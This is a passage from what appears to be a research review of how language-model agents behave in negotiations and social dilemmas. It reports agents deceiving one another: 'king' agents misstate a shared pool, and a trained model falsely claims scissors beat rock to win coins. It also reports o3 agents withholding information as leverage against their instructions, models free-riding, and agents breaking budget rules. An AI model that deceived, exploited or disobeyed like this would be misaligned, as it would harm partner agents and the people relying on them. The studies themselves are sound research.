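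The agents also lost money through their own mistakes. Some buyers went over budget, and some sellers accepted less than the wholesale cost, although their instructions forbade it. Buyers with larger budgets accepted smaller discounts on the same products, even though Zhu and colleagues hadn't told the sellers the buyers' budgets.

### Skill, habit or targeting?

To deliberately exploit a weaker agent, a strong agent would have to adapt its offers to its partner. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) tested whether language models do this. The models could usually state the other side's preferences but didn't reliably use them to plan offers. Opening offers and a tendency to accommodate the other side had more influence on the outcome.

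*The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique et al., 2025) also found that opening offers mattered. In one experiment, six models bargained over an item worth 40 to the seller and 60 to the buyer. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles, while GPT-4.1 mini did poorly in both. When Gemini 2.5 Pro bargained with a copy of itself over items of varying value, the correlation between the first proposal and the final price was about 0.91. The models also favored round numbers such as 50, whatever the item was worth to the seller. A weaker model could therefore lose simply because it tends to open with a poor offer.

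In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. They could predict a model's share of the gains better from which company made it than from how capable it was. Within OpenAI's family, replacing GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini as the buyer lowered the buyer's share only from 37.9% to 35.2%. But Alibaba's most capable Qwen model kept just 27% when it sold to top models from the other companies.

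The prompt gave both agents the rate at which each side's gains would lose value with delay. These rates mattered even more, accounting for 90% of the explained variation in how the agents divided the gains. An owner could therefore make a capable agent weak by choosing the wrong rate in the prompt.

Capability mattered more for avoiding losses. In 19.2% of negotiations, the least capable models accepted a contract that lost money for one side, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and none for the most capable. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic check that rejects such contracts. This would protect a weak agent from losing money, but the agent could still end up with almost none of the gains.

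### A larger total and a smaller share

A stronger agent can also help its partner by finding a deal worth more in total. Suppose two weak agents find a deal worth 10 points and take 5 each. If a stronger agent replaces one of them and finds a deal worth 12, its partner gains one point from an equal split but loses one point if the stronger agent takes 8.

In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues had over 30 models play more than 5,000 games in which they divided items, negotiated treaties or decided which shared projects to fund. More capable models raised the joint gains and also took more from weaker partners. Among the most capable models of the time, the stronger side's share went from fair to exploitative. Letting a model reason for longer didn't reliably improve its results.

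Here "exploitative" means taking more than a fair benchmark would give. A thesis version, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), used the Nash bargaining solution as the benchmark for items and treaties. This is the division that maximizes the product of the agents' gains over having no deal. A weak agent can get less than this and still be better off than with no deal, so the measure detects unequal shares but not how they arose.

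The thesis lists treaties among the games with the strongest signs of exploitation, while the later abstract describes them as the game that copes best with gaps in capability. In the thesis's preliminary games with more than two agents, coalitions sometimes increased the stronger agents' advantage. Coalitions could lead to exclusion, as they did in the alliance games between ordinary learning agents.

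### A leader with power over a shared pool

Unequal power can have a much larger effect than unequal skill. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave four agents a shared pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. An agent could take up to $30 a round. Whatever remained then doubled, up to a maximum of $120, but the pool collapsed if less than $12 was left. If agent $i$ took $z_i$ and the pool had $P$ left after everyone had taken their share, the agent earned

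$$\frac{z_i}{3} + \frac{P}{4}.$$

Taking $3 therefore gained an agent $0.25 in that round and cost each of the others $0.75.

In some games, one agent was a boss, who moved last after seeing what the others had taken. In others, one agent was a king, who also moved last but could take everything left. In a third type, the king could also lie to the others about the size of the pool. All four agents in a game used the same model, so the subordinates had the same ability as the leader but less power.

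The table shows the average percentage of the remaining pool that each leader took per round. Equality is calculated with the formula from the first section and has a minimum of 0.25 for four agents.

| Model | Boss | King | King who can lie | Equality without a leader | Equality with a king who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | 30% | 48% | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | 37% | 38% | 59% | 1.00 | 0.88 |
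| o3 | 18% | 42% | 21% | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36% | 40% | 87% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| o4-mini | 36% | 90% | 80% | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% | 96% | 96% | 1.00 | 0.55 |

Across all eleven models that Borah tested, equality fell by an average of 4% with a boss, 15% with a king and 29% with a king who could lie. When kings could lie, the six models in the table announced a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. Most understated the pool, which encouraged the others to take less. Each condition had only five runs, and some results varied widely between runs.

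GPT-4o and Gemini-3.1-Flash held back the most as kings. Gemini took 15% of what remained, and with both models the pool lasted all 12 rounds in every run. But in the GPT-4o run that Borah shows in detail, the king took little until the last round and then took a large share, when it no longer needed to preserve the pool. This is exploitation, because the king gained from the others' restraint.

The greediest kings hurt themselves as well as the others. With GPT-4o-mini, the pool collapsed in the first round of every run, and all four agents together earned about $42. Four equal agents using the same model earned $1,032 over 12 rounds, or about $258 each, which is far more than the king earned. The pool collapsed even though the model could work out a sustainable amount, which it did correctly every time in a separate test.

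Borah also checked whether the word "king" had prompted the models to play a greedy ruler. Neutral labels barely changed how GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini behaved.

In an earlier experiment, human kings took $18.16 on average. GPT-4o kings took a similar amount in their first round, $17.40, while GPT-4o-mini kings took $72.60. GPT-4o's first-round restraint is less impressive than that of the human kings, who had no future pool to protect because their game lasted only one round.

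### When helping costs nothing

An agent may also fail to help others when it has nothing to gain by refusing. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested this with groups of ten agents that all used the same model. To finish a task, an agent needed four pieces of information, usually held by other agents. Agents could request and send as many pieces as they liked without penalty, and a sender kept its own copy. The prompt told the agents to maximize the group's total revenue.

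An ideal group would complete about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Groups using OpenAI's o3 completed 17% of that, while groups using the less capable o3-mini completed 50%. Across eight models, performance was almost uncorrelated with a standard ranking of general ability.

Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to find out why groups did badly. If a program makes all the requests, a poor result suggests that agents aren't sending what others ask for. If a program answers all the requests, a poor result suggests that agents are failing to ask for information or submit finished tasks.

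| Model | Tasks completed, no automation | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

The o3 agents could do the work but often withheld information. In 39% of their private notes, they wrote about withholding it or using it as leverage. Yadav and colleagues found no such notes from Gemini-2.5-Pro.

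The evidence against o3-mini is weaker. Its agents answered about 95% of requests when they made the requests themselves, and their output fell when a program made the requests for them. Perfect requests alone shouldn't reduce output, so the large number of automated messages may have changed how the agents behaved.

A small bonus for sending information also helped to separate unwillingness from inability. The bonus, worth a tenth of a task for each piece sent, nearly tripled o3's output but raised GPT-4.1-mini's by only a fifth, to about 7% of the ideal. This is the pattern we would expect from the pay test in the previous section.

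Withholding information is close to exclusion, because it keeps another agent from something it needs. But the agents in each group were equally capable, and the experiment doesn't show that they withheld information from any particular member. A weaker agent that depended more on others' help would probably be harmed most by this.

### Reasoning models that free-ride

In a public goods game, by contrast, an agent gains by withholding its contribution. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play such a game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The game multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the total equally among its members. If all seven were in one group, an agent got back about 0.23 tokens for each one it gave.

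Agents could choose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group without these options. The prompt explained the rules but didn't give the agents a goal.

| Model | Average contribution | Decisions to give 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
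| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The models that reason at length before answering generally contributed less, and o1-mini's stated reason was that giving nothing would maximize its payoff. But o3-mini at medium effort never free-rode in this sense, and the figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run. The result suggests that stronger reasoning need not bring cooperation, but these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so it is not a guide to how current models behave.

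The game also doesn't show what happens to a weaker member, because all seven agents were the same. When nearly everyone stops contributing, the whole group is worse off and there is no clear victim.

### Language models trained in the game

Language models that learn from a game's rewards can be compared more directly with the agents in Gathering and Harvest. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained several open models this way in three social dilemmas. Each agent learned from its own reward, whereas the language-model teams in which some agents became lazy had a shared reward. Every model family tested became greedy in all three games, even when it cooperated at first.

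In one of the games, Trust-and-Split, two agents divide ten coins each round. Each agent has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands determine which agent values each coin at 10 points and which values it at 1. The agents exchange messages, and then each proposes how many coins to take. If the agent who values the coins more always takes them all, each agent averages 50 points a round. After training on individual rewards, the agents reported their hands honestly but each proposed to take all ten coins, and each averaged 27.5 points.

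Piche and colleagues then trained a model with 7 billion parameters against GPT-OSS-120B, a fixed model with 120 billion parameters, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one, and its reward rose while its partner's fell. Sometimes it falsely claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins, and the large model accepted this. The large model was the weaker member because it couldn't learn from its losses, much like the partner that had stopped training in Weis and colleagues' experiments.

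Training can also turn a poor bargainer into a strong one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter buyer against a fixed seller that started from the same model. If the buyer had a budget $B$, the seller's cost was $C$ and they agreed on a price $P$, the buyer's reward was

$$\frac{B-P}{|B-C|}.$$

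When a deal could benefit both sides, the buyer's score was the share of the possible gains it captured. At first, the buyer opened with offers close to its full budget. It then learned to make very low offers, which led to deadlocks, and later to combine low offers with persuasion. By the end, it captured more of the gains than untrained models over ten times its size. A program prevented the seller from accepting less than its cost, so the buyer couldn't profit by tricking it into a loss, but nothing guaranteed the seller a fair share.

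Training agents to maximize their combined reward made them cooperate in Trust-and-Split, but greedy outsiders could exploit them. Piche and colleagues found that the cooperators averaged 17.5 points against greedy agents, which averaged 50.6.

Their remedy, Advantage Alignment, trains an agent to reciprocate. Standard training reinforces an action according to its advantage for the agent, $A_t^1$. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

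$$A_t^1 + \beta\gamma A_t^2 \sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A_k^1,$$

where $A_t^2$ is the partner's advantage and $\beta$ sets the strength of the added term. If the agent has recently done better than expected, the sum is positive, and training also reinforces actions that help the partner. If the agent has done worse than expected, training reinforces actions that hurt the partner.

These agents averaged 41.6 points with one another in Trust-and-Split, and 26.2 against greedy agents, which averaged 30.0. When Piche and colleagues kept one of these agents fixed and trained a new selfish agent against it, the new agent learned to cooperate. But two of the eight training runs still ended with greedy behavior, and the method needs access to both agents' rewards during training.

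Like ostracism, Advantage Alignment could penalize a weak partner for its failures, because the sum depends only on the agent's own results. When partners that always cooperated played Trust-and-Split against agents trained with this method, they already scored lower, averaging 37.1 points to the agents' 44.9.
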